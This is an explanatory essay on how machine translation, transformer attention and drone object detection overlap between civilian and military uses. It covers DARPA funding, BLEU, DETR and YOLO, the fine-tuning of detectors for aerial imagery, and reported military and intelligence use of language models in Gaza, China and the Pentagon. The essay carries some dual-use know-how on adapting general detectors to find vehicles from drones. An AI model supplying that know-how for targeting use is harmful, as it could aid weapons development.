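In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, launched Strategic Computing, a programme that spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA planned three demonstrations, one for each service: a vehicle that could drive itself for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a battle management system to help Navy commanders follow events at sea and plan their response. To support all three, DARPA paid for faster computers and research on vision, speech, language and programs that imitated an expert's reasoning.

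The language research was meant to let officers question a computer in ordinary English and to let the computer interpret naval messages. Although this was not translation, Strategic Computing is the clearest case of one military sponsor paying for language, machine vision and battle management under a single plan. The Rome centre had similarly broad interests by this time. *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes it as a pioneer of AI and of "battlefield data fusion", which means combining reports from many sensors into one picture.

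Shared funding doesn't show that the programs had much in common technically. In the 1980s, vision and language researchers mostly used different methods, and DARPA wanted to combine their products in one system.

DARPA returned to translation in the early 1990s and stayed with it for more than two decades. Three large programmes concentrated on Arabic and Chinese:

- TIDES, from about 2000, aimed to let English speakers find and understand information in languages that they could not read. It covered searching and summarising as well as translation.
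- GALE, from 2005, added speech, so that a system could transcribe a foreign broadcast, translate it and pick out the facts an analyst had asked for. Teams that missed their yearly accuracy targets could lose their funding.
- BOLT, from 2011, took on informal language such as text messages and online chat, including Egyptian Arabic.

The purpose, as DARPA said, was to serve soldiers and intelligence analysts. But research teams published much of what they found, and anyone could use it.

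### BLEU, a score for translations

The most widely used product of this period is probably the formula for scoring machine translations in *BLEU* (2002), by Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu of IBM. Teams that changed their translation programs used to need people to judge whether the output had improved, which was slow and expensive. *BLEU* offered a cheaper method, a program that measures how much of the wording in a machine's translation matches one or more human translations.

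For runs of one, two, three and four words, BLEU calculates precision, the share of the machine's runs that also occur in a human version. A run earns credit only as many times as it appears in that version. A machine that printed "the" seven times would therefore score two out of seven for single words against "the cat is on the mat", instead of full marks.

The final score is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

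where p₁ to p₄ are the four precisions and B is a penalty for translations that are too short. If the machine's version has *c* words and the human one has *r*, then B is 1 when *c* is larger than *r*, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

Suppose that the human translation is "the committee will meet on Monday in Geneva" and the machine leaves out "on". All seven of the machine's words match, as do five of its six word pairs, three of its five triples and one of its four runs of four words. The product of these fractions is 0.125, and its fourth root is 0.59. Because the machine's sentence is one word short, B is 0.87 and the score is about 0.52. Most readers would call the translation perfect. BLEU can give good single sentences low scores like this, so researchers calculate it over a whole set of texts.

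The IBM team tested BLEU, its automatic score for translations, on Chinese news stories translated into English by three programs and two people. Over the whole set, BLEU ranked the five translators in the same order as human judges did. It remains a crude measure, because a good paraphrase can score badly and a translation that drops the word "not" loses very few points.

The four researchers acknowledged partial support from DARPA, under a contract that a US Navy command monitored. DARPA then had the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, build its tests for TIDES around their method, BLEU. Judged by its funding, BLEU therefore has a partly military origin, but its formula is not specifically military and would score translations of a weather forecast and an intercepted message in the same way.

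### Weather, parliaments and the web

ALPAC had considered only the needs of American officials and scientists, which were mostly for translation from Russian into English. Canada and the European Community needed translation because their own laws required it. Canada publishes official information in English and French, and its government paid a group at the University of Montreal to automate the translation of weather forecasts. Their system, Météo, went into daily use in 1977 and translated forecasts for more than twenty years. It succeeded because forecasters use a small vocabulary and a few standard sentence structures. Human translators handled the sentences it couldn't analyse.

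The Canadian government next gave the same group a much harder project, translating maintenance manuals for the Aurora, a new patrol aircraft the armed forces were buying. The project ended in 1981, largely because it cost too much. By most measures the weather system was civilian and the aircraft system at least partly military, yet the same researchers built both for the same government.

By the mid-1970s, the European Commission had to handle six official languages. It bought a version of SYSTRAN, the program the Air Force had paid Toma to develop. NASA was already using SYSTRAN (Toma, 1976), and Commission staff went on to use it for decades. The Commission also paid for its own large research programme, Eurotra, which trained many specialists but never produced a working system for the Commission's translators.

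In the late 1980s a group at IBM took up Weaver's statistical idea. Brown and colleagues, in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), named him as its source. They needed a huge number of sentences in two languages, and they found them in the records of the Canadian parliament. Their method treats a French sentence as an English one that has become garbled on the way. For each possible English original *e* of a French sentence *f*, the program multiplies two probabilities:

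P(e) × P(f | e)

To translate a French sentence, the program looks for the English sentence with the highest product of two probabilities. The first is how likely anyone is to write the English sentence, and the second is how likely it is to be translated as the French one. The program learns both from examples, so nobody has to write rules of grammar.

IBM began this work as company research, but by the early 1990s DARPA was paying for part of it. From then on, civilian and military work are hard to separate. Google's translation service at first relied on SYSTRAN for most languages, but in 2006 the company introduced its own statistical system, starting with Arabic. Franz Och, who led the system's development, had come from a university institute in California that did research for DARPA. In 2005 his team at Google had come first for Arabic and Chinese in the tests that grew out of TIDES.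 Google paid for the service, which was meant for people who wanted to read foreign websites.

The transformer, the design on which almost all large language models depend, also came from Google. Vaswani and seven colleagues, all working there, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer weighs each word against the others in a passage, an approach distantly related to Weaver's idea about context. The team tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. For German, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, where 100 is a perfect match, and beat the best earlier system by more than two points. The German training data included the translated debates of the European Parliament.

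The paper lists no military sponsor. The work was a company project, but it drew partly on earlier work that had received civilian and military public funding. European governments had paid for the parliament's translations, and DARPA had helped pay for the score. The use of attention in translation came from a university group in Montreal whose funding was largely Canadian and civilian.

### What a grant can tell us

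The American records are good evidence that machine translation had military purposes from the start. The Air Force funded it to read Soviet science, the Army wanted translation at its headquarters, and DARPA chose languages that mattered to intelligence analysts. The Canadian and European records are equally good evidence that civilians wanted the technology for their own reasons.

The effect of the military money is harder to judge. The Air Force sustained SYSTRAN when few others would have paid for it. But Canada's government got its weather translation system working in the 1970s without a military purpose, and IBM started on statistics before DARPA contributed. Ideas also came from people who weren't paid from any translation budget. *The History and Promise of Machine Translation* traces the field's changes of direction to information theory, the study of signs and other disciplines,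 whose influence can't be measured from a list of grants.

Funding is an even poorer guide to whether the technology is military now. The European Commission used SYSTRAN, which was first funded by the military, to translate farm regulations, and an army could use a transformer, which was first funded by a civilian sponsor, in a targeting system. Funding records also don't show whether a program that translates Arabic shares its methods with one that finds vehicles in drone video, because that depends on how the two programs work.

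## What translation, drone vision and targeting software have in common

Translation programs and the detectors that find vehicles in drone video often share a calculation called attention. It is the core of the transformer, which was designed to translate text and which engineers soon applied to photographs with few changes. But many drones still use an older design, and a working weapon needs much that a translator lacks.

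### How a transformer translates a sentence

The transformer that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) described in *Attention Is All You Need* translates a sentence in four steps:

1. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For English and German together, the team used about 37,000 different tokens.
2. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The basic model used 512 numbers per token. The program adds other numbers to mark each token's place in the sentence, because attention by itself takes no account of word order.
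3. Attention mixes the vectors, so that the numbers for each word come to reflect the words around it.
4. An output layer turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a likely one, adds it to the translation and goes on to the next.

For step 3, the model calculates three more vectors for each token, called its query, key and value. The program compares a token's query with every token's key to decide how much each one should count, and then mixes the values in those proportions. The formula is

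softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables of queries, keys and values, with one row per token. QKᵀ multiplies every query by every key, which gives a score for each pair of tokens. d is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Weaver's example of an ambiguous word was "fast". Suppose that in the two-word text "held fast", the query for "fast" is (1, 0), the key for "held" is (2, 0) and the key for "fast" is (0, 1), so d is 2.

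| | "held" | "fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Query times key | 1×2 + 0×0 = 2 | 1×0 + 0×1 = 0 |
| Divided by √2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| e to that power | 4.11 | 1 |
| Weight (share of 5.11) | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The new vector for "fast" is therefore 80% the value of "held" and 20% its own value. If those values were (10, 0) and (0, 10), the result would be about (8, 2). Later layers can use these numbers to process "fast" as meaning motionless here.

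Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too uneven. Without this step, the weights in this example would be 0.88 and 0.12, and the gap tends to grow with longer vectors. When one token has nearly all the weight, training can adjust the model very little. The basic model runs the calculation eight times in parallel in each layer, with different queries, keys and values, so that one word can draw on several parts of the sentence for different reasons.

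Training the basic transformer took 12 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, using about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. Most large language models keep only the half of the transformer that generates text. They use the same attention formula, which is not specific to words.

### From image patches to labelled boxes

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, gave a transformer photographs instead of sentences. They cut each picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels by 16, so a photograph 224 pixels square gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196. Each patch has three colour values per pixel, or 768 numbers, which the model multiplies by learned weights to produce a vector. It then processes the patch vectors the same way it would process vectors for words.

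The arithmetic is the same as in the "held fast" example. Suppose one patch shows a wheel and the other the side of a lorry. If the wheel's query is (1, 0), the lorry's key is (2, 0) and the wheel's own key is (0, 1), the weights are again 0.80 for the lorry and 0.20 for the wheel. The wheel's vector now contains information about the lorry it belongs to.

That model gives one label to a whole picture. A drone operator or targeting analyst also needs to know where things are, which requires object detection. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a transformer that produces labelled boxes. It takes in vectors for the parts of an image and mixes them with attention. A second stack of layers starts from a fixed set of learned vectors, each of which can become one object. The output layer turns each of these into four numbers for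 the centre, height and width of a box, plus a label such as "truck" or "no object". DETR produces all its boxes at once, unlike a translation model that writes one token after another.

Training also differs from that of a translation model. The program pairs every real object with exactly one of the model's boxes, choosing the pairs with the lowest total error. It then adjusts the weights to correct wrong labels and badly placed boxes. Because each lorry is paired with only one box, the model learns not to report the same lorry twice.

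DETR is a hybrid because an older kind of network first shrinks the picture to a coarse grid. Some later detectors go straight from patches to boxes. One is OWLv2, which Tsourveloudis (2026) tested in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* OWLv2 processes image patches together with words, so text and vision share a model as well as a formula. A user can type "oil tanker" and get boxes around anything that matches.

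### Why many drones use an older design

DETR was about as accurate overall as a well-tuned detector of the older kind. It was better on large objects but worse on small ones, which is a handicap when the camera is high above the ground.

The older kind, the convolutional network, uses small grids of learned numbers called filters. The program slides each filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. One filter may produce high totals along vertical edges and another at corners. Later layers apply more filters to those totals, until the combinations correspond to wheels and then to lorries.

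A filter covers only a small neighbourhood and uses the same weights for every picture, whereas attention calculates new weights for each picture and can connect its opposite corners. The advantage of the convolutional design is that it builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a lorry looks the same wherever it is in the frame. A transformer has to learn both. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their transformer was a few points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks after training on a medium-sized collection of images. It matched or beat them only after training on 14 million to 300 million images.

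The most popular detectors for small devices are the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. *YOLO26* (2025) describes them as finding and labelling everything in a single pass through a convolutional network. They are fast enough to run on board a drone. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports 24.3 images a second on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, at a peak of 11.4 watts. The paper gives 20 images a second as the usual minimum for a drone flying below 30 km/h.

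Convolutional models aren't always the best choice, even on small computers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices*, compared YOLO models with transformers derived from DETR on three Jetson boards, using drone pictures of weeds in a soybean field. A small YOLO model was the fastest, but a medium-sized transformer offered one of the two best compromises between speed and accuracy. *High-Frequency Semantics and Geometric Priors for End-to-End Detection Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers detected small objects in drone pictures considerably better than older convolutional detectors did, though the paper also introduces its own transformer.

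The two designs are also merging. Recent YOLO versions include attention, and version 12 makes it central. So a drone's detector may rely on the same core calculation as a translator, use a little of it, or share only the general training method.

### Adapting general models to pictures from above

Recent tests suggest that a general model works badly on a drone without further training, even though the designs are so similar.

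Tsourveloudis tested five detectors trained on ordinary ground-level pictures on 3,592 aerial and satellite images containing 86,558 objects of 80 kinds. The best detector, OWLv2, found only 24.7% of the objects, and about 69% of its detections were wrong. (He calls this the false positive rate, a term that more often means the share of non-targets that a detector flags.) Another model, Grounding DINO, found just 218 objects when he gave it all 80 names at once.

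Tsourveloudis attributes most of the failure to confusion between names, because Grounding DINO's combined score for accuracy and coverage rose fifteenfold when he gave it only the names of objects that were in each picture. That explains part of the failure, but even with this help the model missed about 96% of the objects. The models had learned from pictures that show a car's wheels, which aren't visible from directly above.

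*DroneFINE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much further training helps, starting with a version of Grounding DINO and two public collections of drone pictures, VisDrone and UAVDT. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a detector finds objects, labels them correctly and draws tight boxes around them.

| Version of the detector | VisDrone | UAVDT |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 16.5 | 9.5 |
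| Final stages retrained | 37.1 | 24.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 38.4 | 22.4 |
| DroneFINE | 38.4 | 26.5 |

Retraining the final stages more than doubled both scores. Full fine-tuning did worse on UAVDT than retraining the final stages, probably because many UAVDT images are nearly identical frames from the same videos, which a model can easily memorise. DroneFINE retrains the final stages and adds small components to the rest of the model. It adjusts 1.54 million numbers, compared with 27.5 million for full fine-tuning.

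Wu and colleagues mention inspection, rescue and delivery as uses for drones. One of the researchers is affiliated with a research academy of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes military electronics. This affiliation doesn't show that the work had a military purpose, but the detector would find lorries equally well for civilian and military users.

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a general vision model trained on ordinary pictures and a second version trained on 493 million satellite images with almost exactly the same settings. According to *DINO Soars* (2026), the general model beat the satellite version and several specialised models on a standard set of satellite tasks.

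*Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether this was a fluke by comparing five models trained on satellite or aerial pictures with five general models of the same basic design, on five collections of overhead images. The specialised training helped in three cases and hurt in two. The general version of DINOv3 ranked best of the 14 models in the study. On one collection it classified 95.2% of scenes correctly, against 72.7% for the satellite version. Two of the specialised models had learned from the same satellite pictures by similar methods, yet one did better than its general counterpart and the other did worse.

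These results don't necessarily contradict the failures that Tsourveloudis found, because the tests were different. Agrawal and colleagues left each model's weights unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top, using a tenth of the labelled pictures, while Tsourveloudis allowed no training. Agrawal and colleagues also set an easier task, naming a whole scene instead of drawing a box around every vehicle in it. Together, the studies suggest that general models already produce useful descriptions of aerial images but lack labelled examples of the things a particular customer wants to find. Collecting those examples may be the harder part for an army.

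### Where civilian and military versions differ

Translation software, drone vision and targeting software each have several layers, from the mathematical design to the way people test the finished product. A system's military character comes mostly from the later layers.

| Layer | Translator | Drone's object detector | Targeting system | Could an outsider tell a military version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
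| Design | Transformer | Convolutional network, transformer or a mixture | Several models, plus databases and maps | Not from the models |
| Weights | Can be identical to the civilian ones | Usually different | Some commercial, some specially trained | Sometimes, by running a copy |
| Training data | Texts in two or more languages | Labelled aerial pictures | Labelled images, reports, target records | Usually, with access to the data |
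| Fine-tuning | Optional | Usually necessary | Necessary for some parts | Not without a copy or the records |
| Sensors and hardware | Phone or server | Camera and small computer | Satellite, drone and other intelligence feeds | Rarely for the drone; from inside for the targeting system |
| Connection to weapons | None | Flight controls of an armed drone | Orders to units, or a direct link | Yes, on close inspection |
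| Testing | Comparison with human translations | Comparison with labelled pictures | Trials with people and real procedures | Only if somebody publishes the results |

Designs move freely between civilian and military work. *Project SCOUT* (2026), a paper on a drone that intercepts other drones, cites YOLO and DETR, as well as civilian work on searching for missing people and inspecting oil pipelines. A targeting system has no single design to compare. Maven, for example, began with computer vision and later included Claude, so it has used both vision and language models, along with a lot of ordinary software.

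Weights are harder to judge because nobody can tell their purpose by reading millions of numbers, but anyone with a copy can run them. A conventional detector has a separate output for each thing it can label, so outputs for five types of tank would be a strong clue to its purpose. With a detector like OWLv2, the user types in the labels, so the weights contain no such clue. A user can search for overturned cars after an earthquake or for rocket launchers with the same weights.

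The training data usually reveals more about a system's purpose, as with Maven's labelled warships, though little can be learned from how the data was made. For the weed study by Wang and colleagues, researchers flew an ordinary DJI camera drone 10 metres above a field, cut the pictures into squares and labelled the plants, including 808 examples of goosegrass and only 46 of ragweed. An army could follow the same steps with armoured vehicles. Some labels wouldn't need to change, since VisDrone already has labels for pedestrians, cars and trucks.

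A company that releases a general model may never learn how others adapt it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that people can fine-tune a model without knowing how its builders made it, and that the builders need not know what the fine-tuning is for. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can at least see what customers send, but it can't once the weights are on somebody else's computer.

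The three systems differ more from each other in hardware than military systems differ from civilian ones. A translator can run in a distant data centre, but a drone that may lose its radio link has to carry its computer. Jetson boards suit both weed-spraying and armed drones because of their weight and power. A targeting system needs data feeds that few civilian organisations combine, such as satellite pictures, intercepted messages and the positions of friendly troops.

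The clearest difference between these uses is whether and how the software's output is connected to a weapon. On an armed drone, the flight controls may steer towards the box that the detector draws around an object. In a targeting system, the box may become an entry on a list that an officer approves. In a traffic survey, a box around a lorry consists of the same four numbers, but they are not passed to a weapon.

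Rescue and military systems also ought to be tested differently, even when they share the same weights, because their errors have different consequences. Tsourveloudis notes that rescuers may prefer a detector that raises many false alarms, since people can dismiss them and a missed survivor may die. In an attack, a false alarm can kill somebody. An army therefore can't rely on a model's score in a rescue test, and must also test the system against smoke, camouflage and an enemy who wants to deceive it.

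### From vision papers to surveillance patents

In a large study in *Nature* (2025), Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues used patents to trace the use of general vision research in surveillance. Surveillance overlaps with targeting because both often involve finding and following people in images.

According to the publisher's press release, carried in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, researchers analysed more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference, published from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, with the United States and China far ahead of other countries. The researchers also examined a random sample by hand. Kalluri, one of the researchers, told 404 Media for *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that the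 sample consisted of 100 papers and 100 patents citing them. Of these, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. Papers often called people "objects", which obscured how much of the research was about people.

Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, quotes her as saying that most people think only a small part of the field is harmful, but that the team found "pervasive and normalised surveillance".

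By contrast, an earlier study, *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), found that only 5.5% of roughly 260,000 computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 concerned any of six surveillance tasks, such as recognising faces or counting crowds. The study used software to identify the tasks in each paper. About half of the 2019 papers were about general-purpose tasks, such as object detection.

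Most of the gap comes from what each team counted. Kalluri and colleagues counted work that extracts data about people, including their homes, streets and offices, and they hand-read only papers that patents had cited. Acharya and colleagues counted papers whose titles or abstracts mention particular tasks, and they deliberately left out general tasks and vehicle tracking. A paper on better object detection could therefore count towards the 90% but not the 5.5%. The lower figure probably underestimates how much research helps surveillance, and the higher one is weak evidence of how many researchers intend to help it.

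Patent citations are also hard to interpret. *Discoverability matters* (2026) explains that a citation can credit work the invention drew on, provide background or satisfy a legal duty to disclose earlier work. Patent examiners add some citations, and scholars disagree about whether these are noise or a good sign of technical closeness. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) defends the method, quoting a description of such citations as "a substantive if a noisy indicator" of the role of earlier science.

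With only 100 papers read by hand, the true share could also be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, which is still very high. The fivefold rise is harder to interpret, because computer vision grew enormously over the same decades, and a bigger field leads to more patents of every kind.

The study is good evidence that open research on computer vision is used to build tools for watching people. It can't show how much of that research ends up in weapons, because shops and police forces also buy surveillance technology, and armed forces keep some of their most important work out of public records.

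### What transfers, and what takes more work

Because the technology overlaps, skills and parts move easily between civilian and military projects. An engineer who can train a weed detector and fit it onto a Jetson board has most of the skills needed to make a vehicle detector for an army. They can also reuse the published design, the software, the board and often the weights of a general model. The *DroneFINE* results give some idea of how much work this saves, since retraining the final stages of a released model took it most of the way to the best score.

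Despite the overlap, a translator can't necessarily guide a weapon. A text-only translator can't take in images, and its output layer produces words rather than the positions a drone needs. Attention would still work on image inputs, but the translator's weights would be wrong for them. Models that accept images, such as Claude and Gemini, are closer, but somebody would still have to supply the camera feed, make the model fast enough and connect its output to the flight controls. Speed alone is a serious obstacle, since DroneFINE handled only 2.8 images a second on a desktop graphics card and a slow-flying drone needs 20.

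The step from translator to targeting system is much shorter, because much of a targeting officer's work is reading, which a general language model can do without retraining. Someone still has to give the model access to the intelligence reports and supply the rest of the system, including the target lists, the maps and the link to the people who fire.

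## How armed forces use translation, summarisation and text generation

Software may transcribe, translate and summarise an intercepted phone call before a targeting officer reads it. Israel's armed forces have used commercial software for some of this work during the war in Gaza, and an intelligence officer has described errors that could have put innocent people on target lists. Well over a million people in the US Defense Department use similar AI models, mostly for paperwork as far as outsiders can tell.

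### From a phone call to an analyst

An intercepted call can go through six steps before anyone acts on it, though armies may combine some steps or change their order.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A system saves the sound, the time and the phone numbers | The line is noisy, or the start is missing |
| Transcription | Software turns the speech into text | It mishears words or invents them |
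| Translation | Software puts the text into the analyst's language | It picks the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word |
| Summary | A language model shortens the text | It drops a "not", or takes a joke seriously |
| Extraction | Software pulls out names, places and dates | It confuses two people with the same name |
| Analysis | A person decides what the call means | The analyst trusts the summary and never plays the recording |

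Errors add up along the way. Suppose that software transcribes 95% of messages correctly, translates 90% correctly and summarises 90% correctly. If a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at another more or less likely, the share of messages free of error is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

So about 2,300 of every 10,000 messages contain at least one mistake. The mistakes are probably not independent, because a crackling line or a strong dialect causes trouble at every step, and this concentrates them in fewer messages. The share of messages free of error would be 90% if the mistakes overlapped completely and 75% if they never did.

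Most of these translation mistakes are harmless, but the dangerous ones make innocent calls sound hostile. Analysts see a disproportionate number of these because they look for calls that sound hostile. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 calls are about weapons and that bad translations make 50 others sound as if they were. Even if the software finds all 20, an analyst who opens the suspicious calls will read 70, of which 50 are innocent.

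If Arabic speakers checked every message and caught four out of five of the faulty ones, the number of faulty messages would fall from 2,300 to about 460. But checking everything uses up much of the time the software saved, so an army in a hurry has a strong reason to check less.

In 2017, police in Israel arrested a Palestinian man over a mistranslated Facebook post that no Arabic-speaking officer had read, according to the AI Incident Database. The man had posted a picture of himself with a bulldozer and the Arabic for "good morning", which Facebook's translation software turned into "attack them" in Hebrew. Officers questioned him for several hours.

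### Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI tools

The most detailed public account of machine translation in a recent war is the Associated Press investigation *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, February 2025). The investigation reported that the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. An intelligence officer said he used Azure to find conversations between two people in a 50-page document, or people giving each other directions. The army could then compare the results with its own targeting systems to work out locations.

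The same officer described two errors. The Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade also means "payment". The software once chose the wrong meaning, and the person verifying the translation missed it at first. The officer happened to be there and caught the mistake, which could have added people talking about payments to target lists.

In the other case, the only incriminating evidence in several people's profiles was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, with at least 1,000 names on it. It was a list of students taking an exam. A perfect translation wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the title was correct and somebody still had to recognise what kind of finals it meant.

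The Israeli military told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated conversation used to identify a target. It also said that AI tools made intelligence more accurate and had often helped to minimise civilian casualties. The grenade story is consistent with the first claim, since somebody did review the translation. It shows that the review can fail, but not how often. The officer caught both errors, and accounts like these can't include errors that nobody noticed.

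Software can also add words that nobody said. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its model for transcribing and translating speech, sometimes makes up text, including violent language. A reader would have trouble spotting this without the recording, and Mednick and colleagues found that listening to the original audio took an extra step. The Microsoft records showed heavy use of transcription, translation and OpenAI models but didn't identify the models, so it is unclear whether the army used Whisper.

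Microsoft later confirmed part of the account, saying in a statement reported by Fortune that it had supplied the Israeli military with Azure AI services, including language translation. It declined to answer questions about how its models helped the army choose targets for airstrikes.

### Unit 8200 trains its own model

Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit that intercepts communications, wanted a tool better suited to spoken Arabic. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that the unit was building its own large language model. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the model's existence, and the officer who led the project had already described it in a public lecture.

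The unit had first asked OpenAI for direct access to its model so that it could run the model on an internal system with no outside connection, but OpenAI refused. The army still bought access to OpenAI's models through Azure. The other obstacle was language. The project's leader said existing models could handle the standard Arabic of newspapers and official documents but not the dialects people speak.

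Unit 8200 collected an enormous amount of spoken Arabic by listening to Palestinians' phone calls. One source said the training material came to 100 billion words, partly from surveillance. Even a call asking somebody to come outside the school was useful, because recordings of ordinary speech are scarce on the internet. Reservists with civilian jobs at technology companies supplied much of the expertise.

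This model is much more clearly military than a commercial translator, because an intelligence unit paid for it, designed it and trained it on intercepted conversations. Yet a model that understood Palestinian dialects would also be useful to a hospital or a phone company, and its builders borrowed the general method and the engineers from civilian industry.

The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024. The investigation couldn't establish whether anyone had used it, and no later public account seems to have settled that. But smaller language models were already translating spoken Arabic into Hebrew, sorting information and searching for words that suggested "troublemaking". Commanders in the West Bank could read translated intelligence and choose people to arrest without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's language centres.

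Sources told +972 Magazine that they were less concerned about the tools' accuracy in the West Bank than about the number of arrests the tools made possible there, since a vague suspicion is often enough to hold a Palestinian without trial. One said that a division commander might simply want 100 arrests a month. Error rates don't measure this problem, because even a flawless translation of an angry phone call gives a commander another person he could arrest, and better software would find more such people.

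### Chinese researchers and open-weight models

OpenAI could refuse Unit 8200 because its models run on servers it controls or licenses. The developer of an open-weight model can't stop an army from obtaining the model, because anyone can download the weights.

Meta released its Llama models this way. In June 2024, a paper by Chinese researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering and analysing military intelligence. The researchers had fine-tuned an early Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny dataset by the field's standards. The paper drew wide attention that November, when Reuters reported on it. The researchers didn't say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

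More recent work can use Chinese models. The Belfer Center describes how researchers at Xi'an Technological University generated military simulations without human help, using a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also publishes its models' weights. It also notes that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with the state's security organs when asked, so a Chinese developer would have little power to refuse.

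Papers like these are good evidence that researchers connected to the Chinese military can adapt open models, which is unsurprising given how little fine-tuning costs. They are weak evidence of what Chinese units use, because researchers publish prototypes that no army adopts, and an army might prefer to keep a valuable system secret.

### Office work on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its whole workforce, on 9 December 2025. In the announcement, the War Department (2025), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, promised that AI would "dominate the digital battlefield for years to come". It also said it had certified the tools for sensitive but unclassified information, which excludes classified intelligence and most targeting work.

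Officials' own examples are much less warlike. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) cites Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, as saying that people use the platform to draft job descriptions, summarise meeting notes and build budgets. Lopez quotes the department describing its version of ChatGPT as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work" in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

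Michael's favourite example is the reports that the Pentagon must write for Congress. He says AI can cut the time needed to draft each one from 200 hours to five (Fortune, 2026). Another official said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to produce its best report in five years, but didn't name the report. Both officials are promoting the platform, and The Next Web notes that the Pentagon has published no error rates. Five hours may also leave little time to check a document that once took 200 hours to write.

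Staff have also built more than 100,000 agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with several steps. Agents may be popular partly because the department is short of people. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that it had lost some very good staff through a resignation programme while the war with Iran was adding to its work.

Some of these agents do work closer to combat. According to Breaking Defense (2026), popular ones draft after-action reports, which record the lessons of an operation, and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. Others describe images. Drafting a staff estimate is office work, but the document may help a commander decide whether and how to attack. The user is supposed to review the draft before submitting it.

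Reports disagree on how many people use GenAI.mil. In June 2026, The Next Web reported 1.5 million *daily* users, while DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) gave the same number without the word "daily". In September, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quoted an official who said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and about 500,000 used it nearly every day, which makes 1.5 million daily users in June very unlikely. But a day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than the official's total. The officials may have been counting different things or using figures from different dates. It is safe to say that more than a million people have tried GenAI.mil, but how many depend on it is much less certain.

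Its use may not stay unclassified. The official whom Harper quoted said that the department would also put leading commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks. On those networks, staff could use the same kind of model to summarise an intercepted call. (Language models have already been at work in Maven, the targeting platform.)

### Influence operations

Armed forces and intelligence services also generate text for outsiders, including for influence operations, in which a government or group tries to change what people believe or do, usually while hiding its own role. A language model can write hundreds of posts in different voices and translate them into languages the operators don't speak, work that once required paid writers.

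The public evidence comes mostly from AI companies and governments that have detected such uses. Al-Monitor's *Claude AI used for missile, influence projects in UAE, Iran, Yemen* (2026) reports that Anthropic found military and government actors across the Middle East had used Claude for war planning and influence campaigns. In May 2024, OpenAI had described similar influence campaigns by operators in Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and saw no sign that its tools had meaningfully increased their audience. That July, the US Justice Department announced action against 968 social media accounts that it said Russians had created with AI. It linked the accounts to a state broadcaster and a security service, neither of which is part of the armed forces.

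A company's record of what customers asked its model to do is better evidence than most outsiders get. But the company has more trouble finding out who a customer really is, and it usually can't tell whether readers believed the posts made with the model. It also sees only its own service, and an operator who has downloaded an open-weight model leaves no such record. Published cases therefore probably over-represent people who were careless or didn't expect to be caught.

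### Do commercial models spread military intelligence capability?

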